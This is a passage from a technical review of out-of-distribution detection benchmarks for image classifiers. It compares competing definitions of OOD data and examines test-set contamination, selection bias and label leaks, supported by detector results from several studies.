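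The networks in their study also differ greatly in quality. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, all four pretrained transformers beat all six convolutional networks on both SVHN and the generated images. Differences that large remain when the OOD dataset changes. Calculated from their entropy results, the rank correlation between SVHN and the generated images is about 0.74 for all ten networks, but about 0.2 for the six convolutional networks alone. The wide residual network ranks fifth of those six on SVHN and first on the generated images. Some of this reordering is noise, since the AUROCs on SVHN vary by about a point between training runs, but the low correlation means that "broadly" mostly describes the gap between the transformers and the convolutional networks.

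OpenOOD's tests of large pretrained models fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues compared DINOv2, a model trained on a very large number of unlabelled images, with an ordinary classifier of the same architecture. DINOv2 was better on near-OOD and far-OOD data, in both the standard and the full-spectrum setting. CLIP clearly beat the ordinary classifier on far-OOD data, but its near-OOD results were mixed.

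Stable rankings also don't show that a benchmark predicts performance in use. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that their generated images could replace a separate OOD dataset, but they say this assumes that conventional benchmarks reflect real-world performance. If those benchmarks were misleading, a new one that agreed with them would be misleading too.

A large advantage from a better pretrained backbone is more likely to hold across benchmarks than one detector's lead of a few points over another. Someone building a system should choose the detector using the system's actual backbone and OOD data as close as possible to what the system will meet. Tajwar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop testing each new method on a few arbitrary pairs and look for narrower problem settings in which detectors perform consistently.

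## What should count as out-of-distribution?

The comparisons so far took the labels "ID" and "OOD" as given, but researchers disagree about which images a detector should reject. They mostly agree that it should reject a photograph of something for which the classifier has no label. They differ mainly over images with covariate shift. Four definitions are in use, and the same detector can score very differently depending on which one is used.

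### The four definitions

Under the most common definition, which depends only on classes, an image is OOD if it shows no ID class. Bitterwolf and colleagues apply this strictly in NINCO, their OOD set for ImageNet-1K, and exclude any image with an ID object, even in the background. They also interpret class names broadly, so an object that matches any one of a class's names can't count as OOD. For example, one name for ImageNet's orangutan class is "Pongo pygmaeus", which covers only the Bornean species, but a Sumatran orangutan is still ruled out because it matches another name, "orangutan". A northern elephant seal does count as OOD, although "sea lion" is an ID class, because the two animals differ biologically (sea lions have external ears, for instance). If they couldn't tell whether an image showed an ID object, they left it out.

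Strict checking makes the OOD labels more reliable, but it doesn't always settle where a class ends. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles, which may have learned to separate animals from vehicles. Whether a cat belongs to a new class or is an unfamiliar member of a known one then depends on whether we describe the classifier as separating dogs from vehicles or animals from vehicles.

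Under the second definition, any change from the training distribution makes an image OOD. If the training photographs were sharp, a blurred photograph of a dog is OOD. This definition makes sense for an operator who wants to know that a camera has gone out of focus, whether or not the classifier still labels the images correctly.

In full-spectrum detection, the detector must instead accept the blurred dog and still reject new classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) introduced it because models are meant to generalise beyond their training data, and a benchmark that treats every unfamiliar-looking image as OOD works against that aim. One of the paper's three benchmarks simulates a system that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays, with training images from a single source in the Valencia region. The detector must accept chest X-rays from other hospitals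 but reject CT scans and X-rays of bones. In another, the ID data are the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the detector must accept the house numbers of SVHN because they show the same ten digits.

The fourth definition depends on the model. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) proposes that a detector should reject any image the deployed classifier would get wrong. That includes every image of a new class, since none of the classifier's labels can be right, and any known-class image that the classifier mislabels, even an ordinary one from the ID test set.

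Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, had already argued for much the same thing under the name "failure detection". They distinguish an outlier label, which records whether an image comes from a different distribution, from a failure label, which records whether the classifier was wrong. They point out that most OOD detection papers give preventing failures as their purpose but test against outlier labels.

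### One drawing, four answers

The table shows what a detector should do with an ImageNet-R drawing of a dog whose breed is one of the ImageNet classes, and with 100 ImageNet-R images in general. The model-specific figures are the accuracies that Averly and Chao report for three classifiers.

| Definition | The drawing | Images to accept out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| New class only | Not OOD, but usually absent from the test | Not tested |
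| Any change | Reject | 0 |
| Full-spectrum | Accept | 100 |
| Model-specific | Accept if the classifier labels it correctly | 36 for ResNet-50, 61 for CLIP with a ResNet-50, 88 for CLIP with a ViT-L/14 |

Averly and Chao also measured how many of these images MSP accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary ID images. With the standard ResNet-50, it accepts 71.6%, which is the error rate if any change counts as OOD. Under the full-spectrum definition, only the rejected images are errors, so the error rate is 28.4%. Under the model-specific definition, the error rate is at least 35.4%, because MSP accepts 71.6% of the images but the classifier labels only 36.2% correctly.

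With CLIP's ViT-L/14, MSP accepts 96.1% of the drawings, so the any-change error rate rises to 96.1%, even though this classifier is more than twice as accurate on them. The full-spectrum error rate falls to 3.9%, and the minimum model-specific error rate to 8.4%. A benchmark that counts every drawing as OOD can therefore penalise a system for having a better classifier. Averly and Chao conclude that a rule for covariate-shifted images that ignores the classifier is "ill-posed".

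### Does a formal definition settle it?

Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work, so they wrote one for OpenOOD v1.5. Under their definition, one distribution over input-label pairs is OOD relative to another if the two do not overlap. Formally, for any share below 100%, there must be a region of pairs that holds more than that share of the OOD distribution and a vanishingly small share of the other. Pictures of cars are OOD for an animal dataset because a car labelled "car" has zero probability in that dataset's distribution.

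The definition is easy to apply to the car but not to the drawing, because it doesn't specify how to choose the ID distribution, which is what the dispute is about. If the ID distribution consists of photographs, a drawing labelled "dog" has zero probability, so a set of such drawings is OOD. If it covers dogs in any style, the drawings are ID. Zhang and colleagues treat drawings as ID in their full-spectrum benchmarks, which fits only the second reading.

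They also say that their definition matches an informal one from an earlier survey, which describes OOD data as samples "to which the model cannot generalize". But the survey's description, unlike their definition, depends on the model. For example, CLIP may generalise to a drawing that a ResNet-50 misclassifies.

Including the label in the definition also makes some images OOD that a detector could hardly be expected to reject. When Yang and colleagues selected classes for ImageNet-OOD, they found violas and violins almost impossible to tell apart in photographs unless they appear side by side. If "violin" is an ID class and "viola" is not, violas are OOD by the formal definition because their label never occurs in the ID data, but the detector receives only the image.

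### What full-spectrum detection does to the scores

Zhang and colleagues found that most detectors lose more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC on OpenOOD's full-spectrum benchmark for ImageNet-1K:

| Detector | Standard near-OOD AUROC | Full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02 | 60.79 |
| GradNorm | 72.96 | 62.70 |
| SHE | 73.78 | 61.21 |
| MOS | 72.85 | 66.17 |

GradNorm scores an image by the size of certain gradients in the network, and SHE compares the image's features with a stored template for each class. MOS sorts the classes into groups and uses this two-level structure. It loses the least of all the methods and goes from 3 points behind MSP to 5 points ahead.

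MSP does worse on the covariate-shifted images than its combined AUROC suggests. The benchmark has 45,000 ordinary ID images and about 50,000 shifted ones, and AUROC over the combined set is the weighted average of the AUROCs for the two parts. Since adding the shifted images lowers MSP's AUROC from 76.02 to 60.79, its AUROC on those images alone must be about 47%, slightly worse than chance. MSP therefore gives shifted images of known classes about the same scores as images of new classes. For MOS, the same calculation gives an AUROC of about 60% on the shifted images.

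The *ImageNet-OOD* experiments suggest that newer detectors have a similar weakness. Yang and colleagues divided ImageNet-R and their own new-class images into 100 subsets each by their distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, measured in the features of a separate network. At similar distances, detectors such as ViM and ReAct responded more strongly to ImageNet-R's change of style than to the new classes. When the researchers zoomed a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier's prediction stayed the same, but the photograph dropped by almost 40% in both detectors' rankings.

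A detector can try to correct for style. In their full-spectrum paper, Yang and colleagues propose a score called SEM, for which a high value means ID:

SEM(x) = log p(x) − log p(xₙ)

Here p(x) is the estimated probability of the image's late-layer features, which mix content and style. The second term, p(xₙ), is the estimated probability of simple first-layer statistics, which mostly reflect style. Subtracting the second term should leave the content if content and style are independent. Training on varied images also helps. Zhang and colleagues got their best full-spectrum near-OOD result, 69.66%, by using SHE on a network trained with AugMix.

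The lost AUROC may not all be due to flaws in the detectors, though. The ResNet-50 classifies 76.18% of the ordinary ID images correctly but only 54.35% of the combined set, which implies about 35% accuracy on the shifted images. A full-spectrum benchmark therefore requires the detector to accept shifted images even though the classifier gets about two-thirds of them wrong. MSP is low when the classifier is unsure, and the classifier should often be unsure about these images.

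### Should a detector get credit for rejecting a drawing?

OpenOOD makes this objection to PyTorch-OOD, which counts such images as OOD. Zhang and colleagues argue that a person sorting dogs and cars wouldn't call a drawn dog unknown. They also argue that if the system gives no answer whenever the detector rejects an image, rejecting shifted images wastes any ability the classifier has to handle them.

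The best reply is that the detector is there to catch a particular classifier's mistakes, and a person's ability to recognise the dog is no evidence that the classifier can. A ResNet-50 mislabels 64% of ImageNet-R, so rejecting the whole dataset would prevent more wrong answers than right ones. But this reply justifies rejecting only the drawings that the classifier mislabels. With CLIP's ViT-L/14, rejecting everything would discard 88 correct answers for every 12 wrong ones it avoided. PyTorch-OOD's rule makes sense when the goal is to detect change itself, and OpenOOD's makes sense when the classifier is robust. Averly and Chao treat both rules as special cases of their own. Rejecting every shifted image is right if the classifier gets them all wrong, and accepting every one is right if it gets them all right.

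### Which detectors do well at catching failures?

The model-specific definition favours MSP, the oldest detector. Averly and Chao compared MSP with four newer scores on a range of ImageNet classifiers. MSP was the best at catching misclassified ID images on every classifier, and generally the best at separating shifted images that were classified correctly from those that were not. No score was clearly the best at detecting new classes.

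Jaeger and colleagues tested more kinds of shift, including unfamiliar subclasses of known classes, and graded the results by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). AURC is the error rate among the answers kept at each confidence threshold, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. Suppose a classifier gives four answers and one is wrong. If the wrong answer has the lowest confidence, the error rates for the top one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and AURC is about 6%. If it has the second-highest confidence, the rates are 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and AURC is about 27%. A more accurate classifier also lowers AURC, so a method can't gain by making the classifier commit extra mistakes that are easy to spot.

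None of the tested methods from the literature beat the softmax baselines across the full range of shifts. With a vision transformer on BREEDS, a dataset with subclasses missing from training, AURC (lower is better) was 10.5% for the softmax baseline MSP and 15.9% for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis did better when the new classes were drastically different, with 4.9% against 5.3% for MSP when house numbers were the ID data and CIFAR-10 objects were the OOD data. The methods designed for OOD detection did best on roughly the task that researchers usually test them on.

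A standard benchmark can also reward a detector for accepting images that the classifier gets wrong. OpenOOD's ResNet-50 misclassifies almost 24% of the ImageNet-1K test images, and the detector is supposed to accept these because they belong to known classes. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues attribute the newer detectors' gains on earlier benchmarks to accepting more misclassified ID images, not to recognising new classes better. Jaeger and colleagues suggest leaving misclassified ID images out of new-class tests so that they don't affect a detector's score.

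### Do current detectors measure the right thing?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that better datasets and scoring rules won't solve the problem. An OOD detector should determine whether an image comes from a different distribution. MSP and similar methods instead measure how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose, while Mahalanobis and similar methods measure how far the image's features are from the training features. Training a classifier only on ID classes also doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes those classes from everything else.

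For example, a ResNet-18 trained on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 is 95% accurate, but the task doesn't require it to tell cats from dogs, so its features for the two largely overlap. When dogs are the OOD class, the Mahalanobis distance method has an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above chance.

To see whether this also happens at the scale of ImageNet, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from features labelled as ID or OOD. A real detector wouldn't have these labels. The oracle still couldn't fully separate ImageNet-1K from ImageNet-OOD, and with the largest DINOv2 model its AUROC was more than 5 points below 100%. They call this error irreducible for any feature-based detector. That is too strong, because a detector that is nonlinear or reads other layers might do better than a linear classifier on one layer. But the result does show that the information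 easily available in the features is incomplete.

Detectors also fail to use some of the available information. When the researchers kept only the feature directions that worked best for a given OOD dataset, Mahalanobis improved by more than 10 points on average. But the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist, so nobody can choose the right directions without knowing what the OOD images will be.

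They tested uncertainty scores on ImageNet photographs that show objects from several ID classes, where a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. The scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Images from the "striped" class of Textures, an OOD dataset, produced no more uncertainty than ID images, and detection was close to chance. This second result is weaker evidence than it looks because Bitterwolf and colleagues had found that the striped images often show zebras, an ImageNet class, so a confident answer may well be correct.

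One of Li and colleagues' language tests has a similar problem. A model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At the usual threshold, the uncertainty scores accepted as in-distribution more than 95% of examples from SNLI, which they count as OOD. But SNLI has the same three labels, so accepting its examples is correct under the full-spectrum definition, though it is a failure if any change counts as OOD.

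Some common ways to improve OOD detection have drawbacks. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of OOD images. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, it improved detection of most new-class datasets but reduced the classifier's accuracy on covariate-shifted images by over 10%. Another method adds an "anything else" class. One network was trained with keyboards and porcupines as ID classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It identified bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice.

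#### What a defender can answer

Li and colleagues want methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input is OOD. By Bayes' rule, this is

p(OOD | x) = π p(x | OOD) / (π p(x | OOD) + (1 − π) p(x | ID))

where π is the share of inputs that are OOD. A defender can point out that the formula needs p(x | OOD), the distribution of the unknown images, and that this is just what nobody has. Ranking images by how improbable they are as ID data is a substitute.

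In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, ID values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD values follow one with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID data ranks values by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A very bad model, centred far to the left, ranks larger values as more likely to be OOD and reaches 92.1%, the highest AUROC possible for this OOD data. Li and colleagues correctly take this as proof that modelling the ID data well and detecting OOD data are different tasks. But if the OOD mean were −2 instead, the bad model would fall to 7.9%, while the perfect one would stay at 85.5%. Ranking by distance from 0 is therefore safer for someone who doesn't know where the OOD data will be.

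A defender can also say that uncertainty is close to the right quantity under the model-specific definition, where the aim is to catch wrong answers. Doubt about the label is a natural sign of a wrong answer, which would explain why MSP does so well in failure detection. But when a classifier confidently calls an airplane a cat, MSP misses the error under all four definitions.

So the criticism is strongest against the claim that a detector built on an ordinary classifier can recognise new classes in general. Such detectors would still help a system that mostly receives images like those in OpenOOD's far-OOD sets, where many of them reach AUROCs above 90%.

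### What this means for benchmark design

Benchmark designers should first decide what the system will do with a rejected image. If the system will collect examples of new categories to learn those categories, new-class detection is the right test, and Yang and colleagues give this reason for keeping it in *ImageNet-OOD*. If the system rejects images to avoid wrong answers, the benchmark also needs failure labels and covariate-shifted images.

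A general benchmark doesn't need a single definition, because it can report results separately for each group of images. Averly and Chao use five groups: correctly classified ID images, misclassified ID images, correctly classified shifted images, misclassified shifted images, and images from new classes. If a paper gives the size of each group and the share that the detector accepts at a common threshold, readers can calculate the error rate under any of the four definitions. They can't do this from a single full-spectrum AUROC, which also changes with the number of shifted images the designers include.

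The threshold is also worth reconsidering. Averly and Chao set it to accept 95% of the correctly classified ID images rather than 95% of all ID images. This makes it stricter, because misclassified images tend to have lower confidence. With this threshold and a ResNet-50, all five detectors accepted fewer new-class images, and MSP improved the most, catching up with the newer detectors.

The new-class definition is practical because its labels are the same for every classifier, so one carefully checked test set can serve many papers for years. Labels based on classifier failures change with the backbone, and even a detector can change them. Averly and Chao, for example, left ReAct out of their comparison because it can alter the classifier's predictions. New-class test sets are therefore worth keeping, as long as papers that use no other kind claim only that their detectors find new classes,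 not that they prevent failures.

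## How do faulty test sets distort the results?

A test of new-class detection works only if the images labelled OOD show new classes. In most of the common test sets for ImageNet-1K, at least a fifth of these images do not. This fault, called ID contamination, usually makes detectors look worse than they are. Processing artefacts have the opposite effect, and a test set made of images that fooled one detector is unfair to that detector. Training a model on a class and then labelling that class as OOD is the most extreme mistake, and it can push a sound detector's AUROC below chance.

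### Known objects in OOD images

Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected about 400 random images from each test set and looked for objects from any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They ignored images they found unclear. The second column of the table gives the share of images that show an ID object, and the third gives 95% of that share, which a later calculation uses. The last column gives the lowest FPR@95 that Rozumnyi and colleagues reported for each full set after running 21 detectors on EVA02-L, a large vision transformer.

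| OOD test set | Images with an ID object | 95% of that share | Lowest measured FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 25.3% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% | 40.2% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 50.7% | 30.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 33.1% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 36.3% | 13.8% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 30.5% | 48.2% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 25.6% | 11.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
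| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19.2% | 18.0% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 5.8% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.2% |

Species consists of photographs of living things, and SSB-easy is the easier part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark. The classes in COOD, ImageNet-1K-OOD and 360OpenSet come from other versions of ImageNet. With samples of this size, the contamination rates could be about 5 percentage points too high or too low.

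Some contamination is categorical, meaning a whole class in the OOD set is the same as an ID class or part of one. For instance, Places has a "hayfield" class, and ImageNet has a "hay" class. The largest group in Species is fungi, which mostly coincides with ImageNet's "mushroom". Other contamination is incidental, where the class is new but a photograph also shows a known object, such as a plane in a picture of the sky or a plate next to a table knife.

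Comparing lists of class names can only catch categorical overlap. Other researchers had already removed four overlapping classes from Textures, including "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed", but 20% of the images in that version still show an ID object. Comparing names can also miss categorical overlap. ImageNet-21K has a class called "police dog", which isn't linked to any dog breed in the dictionary of concepts behind ImageNet. Most of the pictures in that class show German shepherds, which are an ImageNet-1K class. The five inspected sets that draw on ImageNet-21K all have contamination rates between 20% and 53%.

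### How contamination penalises better models

Bitterwolf and colleagues compared a vision transformer with a weaker ResNet-50 on a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. "Pole" is an ImageNet class. The transformer recognised the pole, so its top softmax probability was high and MSP accepted the image. The ResNet-50 didn't recognise anything, so MSP rejected it. Because the photograph is labelled OOD, the test counted the acceptance as an error and the rejection as a success. For another photograph, of a flying fox with oranges in the background, the ResNet-50 wrongly predicted "squirrel monkey", but its confidence was so low that MSP rejected the image, and the test again counted this as a success.

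To measure the effect, they computed FPR@95 on the original samples and again on the images that they had confirmed as OOD. These are the results for one vision transformer:

| Test set | MSP, original | MSP, cleaned | Mahalanobis, original | Mahalanobis, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 39.9% | 58.3% | 32.0% |
| Species | 66.2% | 40.7% | 49.5% | 16.3% |

Both detectors do much better on the cleaned images, and the gap between them widens. On the original Places images, Mahalanobis is only about 1 point better than MSP, a difference a reader could easily dismiss as noise, but on the cleaned images it is 8 points better. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's supposed errors were images that contained an ID object.

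The published results for SSB-hard seem to overstate the effect of cleaning. With the ViM detector on a similar transformer, they list an FPR@95 of 59.9% before cleaning and 32.2% after. The full sample had 400 images, and no whole number of images out of 400 gives 59.9%. However, 115 out of 192 does, and 192 is the number of images that the researchers removed, leaving 208 clean ones. The "before" figure therefore seems to describe only the removed images. If so, the FPR@95 for the whole sample was 45.5%, and cleaning lowered it by 13 points rather than 28. The figures for SSB-easy, ImageNet-1K-OOD and 360OpenSet show the same pattern.

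### What would a perfect detector score?

Suppose that a share c of the test images show ID objects, and that the detector accepts a share a of those and a share b of the true OOD images. Then

FPR@95 = c·a + (1 − c)·b

A perfect detector accepts no true OOD images, so b is zero. If the contaminated images behave like ordinary ID data, the detector accepts 95% of them, because its threshold accepts 95% of ID images. Its FPR@95 is then 0.95c, which is 39.5% for SSB-hard. Its AUROC would be 1 − c/2, or 79.2% for SSB-hard, because a contaminated image would outscore a random ID image half the time.

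On SSB-hard, however, Rozumnyi and colleagues measured an FPR@95 of 33.1% and an AUROC of 92.7% with ViM, both better than the supposedly perfect scores. The measured FPR@95 is better than the supposedly perfect value on nine of the eleven sets in the table, and on Places it is less than half of 0.95c. Sampling error in the contamination rates can't explain a gap that large.

The assumption that contaminated images behave like ordinary ID data must therefore be wrong. Even if ViM had rejected every true OOD image in SSB-hard, an FPR@95 of 33.1% would mean that it accepted only about 80% of the contaminated ones (33.1/41.6). On Places, the best detector accepted at most 43% of the contaminated images. These low rates are plausible because an incidental object may be small, partly hidden or next to something unfamiliar, while photographs in the ImageNet test set usually show the object more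 clearly. Picking the lowest of 21 values for each set also contributes, because it favours detectors that reject many of the set's images for any reason.

A detector would have an FPR@95 of roughly 0.95c if it recognised known objects as reliably in these images as in ordinary ID images and made no other mistakes. This isn't a minimum, because a detector can score lower by rejecting images that it should accept, and one that rejected all of SSB-hard would have an FPR@95 of zero. If a new method lowers FPR@95 on SSB-hard from 45% to 35%, readers can't tell whether it got better at recognising new classes or worse at recognising known ones.

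### SSB-hard in OpenOOD

This matters for OpenOOD because version 1.5 uses SSB-hard as one of its two near-OOD sets for ImageNet-1K. The near-OOD score averages the results on both sets, so SSB-hard counts for half of it. Zhang and colleagues removed overlapping images from the OOD sets for CIFAR, including 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. But they list SSB-hard with 49,000 images, which is its full size.

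The other near-OOD set is NINCO, in which Bitterwolf's group checked every image for ID objects. If the contaminated images in SSB-hard behaved like ID data, a perfect detector would average about 90% AUROC across the two sets. The real limit is probably higher, for the reasons above, but nobody can determine it from the published scores. The ImageNet-200 benchmark also uses SSB-hard, but the contamination rate there is probably lower because only 200 classes count as known.

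Contamination may also have affected which test sets OpenOOD calls near and far for ImageNet, because its developers sorted them by how well detectors performed. Textures is in the far group, but Rozumnyi and colleagues measured a higher FPR@95 on it (21.2%) than on NINCO (16.9%), which is in the near group. They also pooled the 2,715 clean images from all eleven inspected samples. The lowest FPR@95 on that pool was 12.2%, lower than on eight of the eleven full sets. Wrong labels therefore seem to make these benchmarks look harder than they are.

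Papers that use OpenOOD can reduce the problem by reporting SSB-hard and NINCO separately. Bitterwolf and colleagues also released their cleaned samples and recommend that papers using the original sets test on these too. The cleaned SSB-hard sample has only 208 images, which is enough to reveal a large distortion but too few to separate detectors that differ by a few points.

### Artefacts and images chosen to fool a model

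Artefacts lower the measured error rate, as happened with the shrunken LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images in early benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues exclude both sets from OpenOOD and, citing a 2020 paper by Jihoon Tack and colleagues, say that the artefacts make detection trivial.

Designers can check for this by resizing photographs of known classes in the same way. If the detector rejects those too, it is probably reacting to the resizing. Even carefully checked sets could have a milder version of the problem. Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that the images in NINCO and ImageNet-OOD come from outside the process that produced ImageNet-1K, so a detector might exploit differences between the sources.

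ImageNet-O has a different problem, the selection bias against MSP mentioned earlier. Its 2,000 images come from ImageNet-21K classes outside ImageNet-1K, and its makers kept images that a ResNet-50 confidently assigned to one of 200 ImageNet classes. Such a bias can be large. Suppose two detectors are equally good, each wrongly accepting 200 of 1,000 candidate images, and their errors are unrelated. If a designer keeps only the 200 images that fooled the first detector, that detector's FPR rises from 20% to 100%, while the second's stays at about 20%.

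In practice, detectors share some of their errors, so the difference would be smaller. It also depends on how similar the tested network is to the one that selected the images. On Bitterwolf and colleagues' cleaned sample of ImageNet-O, MSP has an FPR@95 of 58.3% with one vision transformer, against 29.1% for Mahalanobis. With a Swin transformer, MSP does better, at 59.9% against 68.0%. So the selection doesn't guarantee that MSP loses, but results on ImageNet-O alone aren't enough to show that a method beats MSP.

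Selecting images by confidence also makes contamination more likely. If a network is confident that an image from a supposedly new class shows a known object, the image may actually show that object. For example, ImageNet-O includes an "analytical balance" class, although "scale" is an ID class.

### A trained class labelled as OOD

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a more severe error on the Tobacco benchmark, a collection of scanned documents. The detector under test switches off parts of a document model's attention mechanism, records how the model's internal representation changes, and measures how unusual those changes are compared with those for ID documents. The benchmark split labeled memos as OOD to create a difficult near-OOD test. But the model had learned to classify memos, and the data used to fit the detector also contained them.

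The detector's AUROC was 32.6%, far below chance. Balachandran then removed memos from the training data, retrained the model and fitted the detectors again. These are the averages over five training runs:

| Method | AUROC with memos in training | AUROC without memos in training |
|---|---|---|
| Detector under test | 32.6% | 91.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 55.5% | 93.7% |
| KNN | 63.4% | 92.4% |
| Linear classifier trained with ID and OOD labels | 100.0% | 98.5% |

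In the original split, every image labelled OOD belonged to a known class, so c was 100% and the formula above gives an AUROC of 50%. The measured AUROC was lower because memos were apparently more typical of the fitting data than the average ID document, so the detector gave them lower OOD scores. A known class with unusual features could also produce an AUROC above 50%. The results varied between training runs, with AUROCs from 31% to 72% for Mahalanobis.

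Two further tests support this explanation. When Balachandran kept the original model and used advertisements, which the model had never seen, as the OOD class, the detector's AUROC was 93.6%. Retraining the model without each of three other document classes in turn gave AUROCs between 82% and 89%.

### A test for the leak

The last row of the table suggests a way to find such errors. A network that has trained on a class usually separates it well from other classes, so a linear classifier that knows the ID and OOD labels can pick it out almost perfectly. But a detector fitted to data that include the class treats it as familiar. Balachandran therefore flags a benchmark split if both of these conditions hold:

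- the labelled linear classifier has an AUROC of at least 95%;
- the better of Mahalanobis and KNN has an AUROC below 65%.

The first condition excludes classes that are new but hard to detect. In a collection of newsgroup posts, for instance, the unsupervised detectors barely recognised posts about Mac hardware as new, with AUROCs of 51% to 60%. The labelled classifier reached only 88%, so the rule correctly didn't flag them.

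For a controlled test, Balachandran used a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100.

| Setting | Cases | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Known classes labelled OOD and left in the fitting data | 20 | 18 |
| The same classes and networks, with those classes removed from the fitting data | 20 | 0 |
| OOD images from another dataset | 12 | 1 |

The rule flagged 18 of 20 leaks and wrongly flagged one of 32 clean settings. Both missed leaks involved the CIFAR-10 class "cat", once with each type of network. Cats seem to lie at the edge of the ID data, so detectors scored them as somewhat unusual even when they were in the fitting data. The false alarm came from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, a pair that is hard to separate even without a leak.

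The first two rows are good evidence that the fitting data cause the effect, since nothing else changes between them. They are weaker evidence that the rule can distinguish a leak from a hard new class. In the 20 matched controls, the network had still trained on the class in question, which makes that class relatively easy to detect once it is left out of the fitting data. Only four of the clean settings paired one CIFAR dataset with the other, and the false alarm was one of those. The 52 settings also share four networks, so they aren't independent.

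The rule is also unreliable on the case that inspired it. It flags the memos in only two of five training runs when applied to the document model's ordinary features. It finds them clearly with the original detector's measurements, but in a CIFAR-10 check using that kind of measurement, it also flagged three of five clean controls. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate rather than proof. Refitting the detector without the suspect class is more reliable. In the controlled test, this raised the better AUROC from 25–78% to 81–100%.

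#### The audit of standard pairs

Balachandran applied the rule to 24 standard combinations of network and OOD dataset, with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID data. The rule flagged only the hard CIFAR pair that had caused the earlier false alarm. This is reassuring about one mistake, the inclusion of OOD images in the fitting data, which is uncommon when those images come from a separate dataset.

The audit doesn't show that the datasets are free of ID contamination. One of them, STL-10, shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so most of its images are mislabelled under the new-class definition when CIFAR-10 is the ID data. The rule didn't flag STL-10 because the detectors reached AUROCs of 77% and 80%, presumably by picking up differences in how the images look. The audit also left out the ImageNet test sets, where Bitterwolf's group found the high contamination rates.

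### Scores below chance without a leak

AUROC can also fall below 50% when the designers have kept the OOD class out of training. In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) studied anomaly detection benchmarks that split a dataset by class. They held out each of ten classes in turn, fitted three standard detectors to unlabelled images of the other nine, and checked whether the held-out class got higher scores.

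They also propose a measure of how much the classes overlap. For each image, it takes the k most similar images and computes the share that belong to a different class. The average over all m images is

L = (1/m) Σᵢ (number of the k neighbours of image i with a different label) / k

The table shows L next to the share of held-out classes with an AUROC below 50%, averaged over the three detectors. L would be about 0.9 if the features contained no information about ten equally common classes. The detectors used either raw pixels or features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images without labels. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

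| Dataset | L, pixels | Classes below chance, pixels | L, autoencoder | Classes below chance, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.24 | 3% | 0.23 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.76 | 43% | 0.79 | 50% |
| Imagenette | 0.78 | 43% | 0.84 | 50% |

When the classes overlap strongly, many images of the held-out class lie in regions full of normal images, while some normal images lie further out. Reversing the score doesn't help, because it improves detection for some classes and worsens it for others, and nobody can know which kind of anomaly a detector in use will encounter next. Ascárate and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks test how the classes happen to overlap in a given set of features, and that papers should report L alongside the results.

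The evidence for L as a warning sign is suggestive but comes from three datasets. L is almost the same for both versions of Fashion-MNIST, but the share of classes below chance rises from 3% in one to 23% in the other, so overlap isn't the only cause. The problem may also be smaller for detectors that use a trained classifier's features, which separate classes much better than pixels or autoencoder features do.

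Balachandran tested a version of this measure on the 52 controlled settings. It separated leaks from clean settings no better than chance, with an AUROC of 52%, against 99.5% for the new rule. The comparison favors the new rule because the overlap measure doesn't use the fitting data, so it can't distinguish a leaked class from its matched control, which differs only in that data. A leaked class can also form a tight group of its own, in which case L is low and the measure misses the leak.

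Someone who gets an AUROC below 50% should therefore first check whether the OOD class is among the training classes or in the fitting data. If it is, the benchmark needs a different OOD class or a retrained model. Otherwise, a high value of L would suggest overlap, and a better detector or features might still separate the classes.

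## How can a clean and difficult test set be built?

An OOD test set is clean if its images show no ID objects, and difficult if they show objects that resemble ID objects. It is hard to achieve both, because the more a new class resembles a known one, the harder it is to be sure which of the two a photograph shows. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that people have to check the images, since a program that could reliably remove ID objects from a set of hard images would already solve the task that the test sets for detectors. Construction methods differ mainly in how designers find candidate images and how thoroughly they check them afterwards.

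### Distance in WordNet

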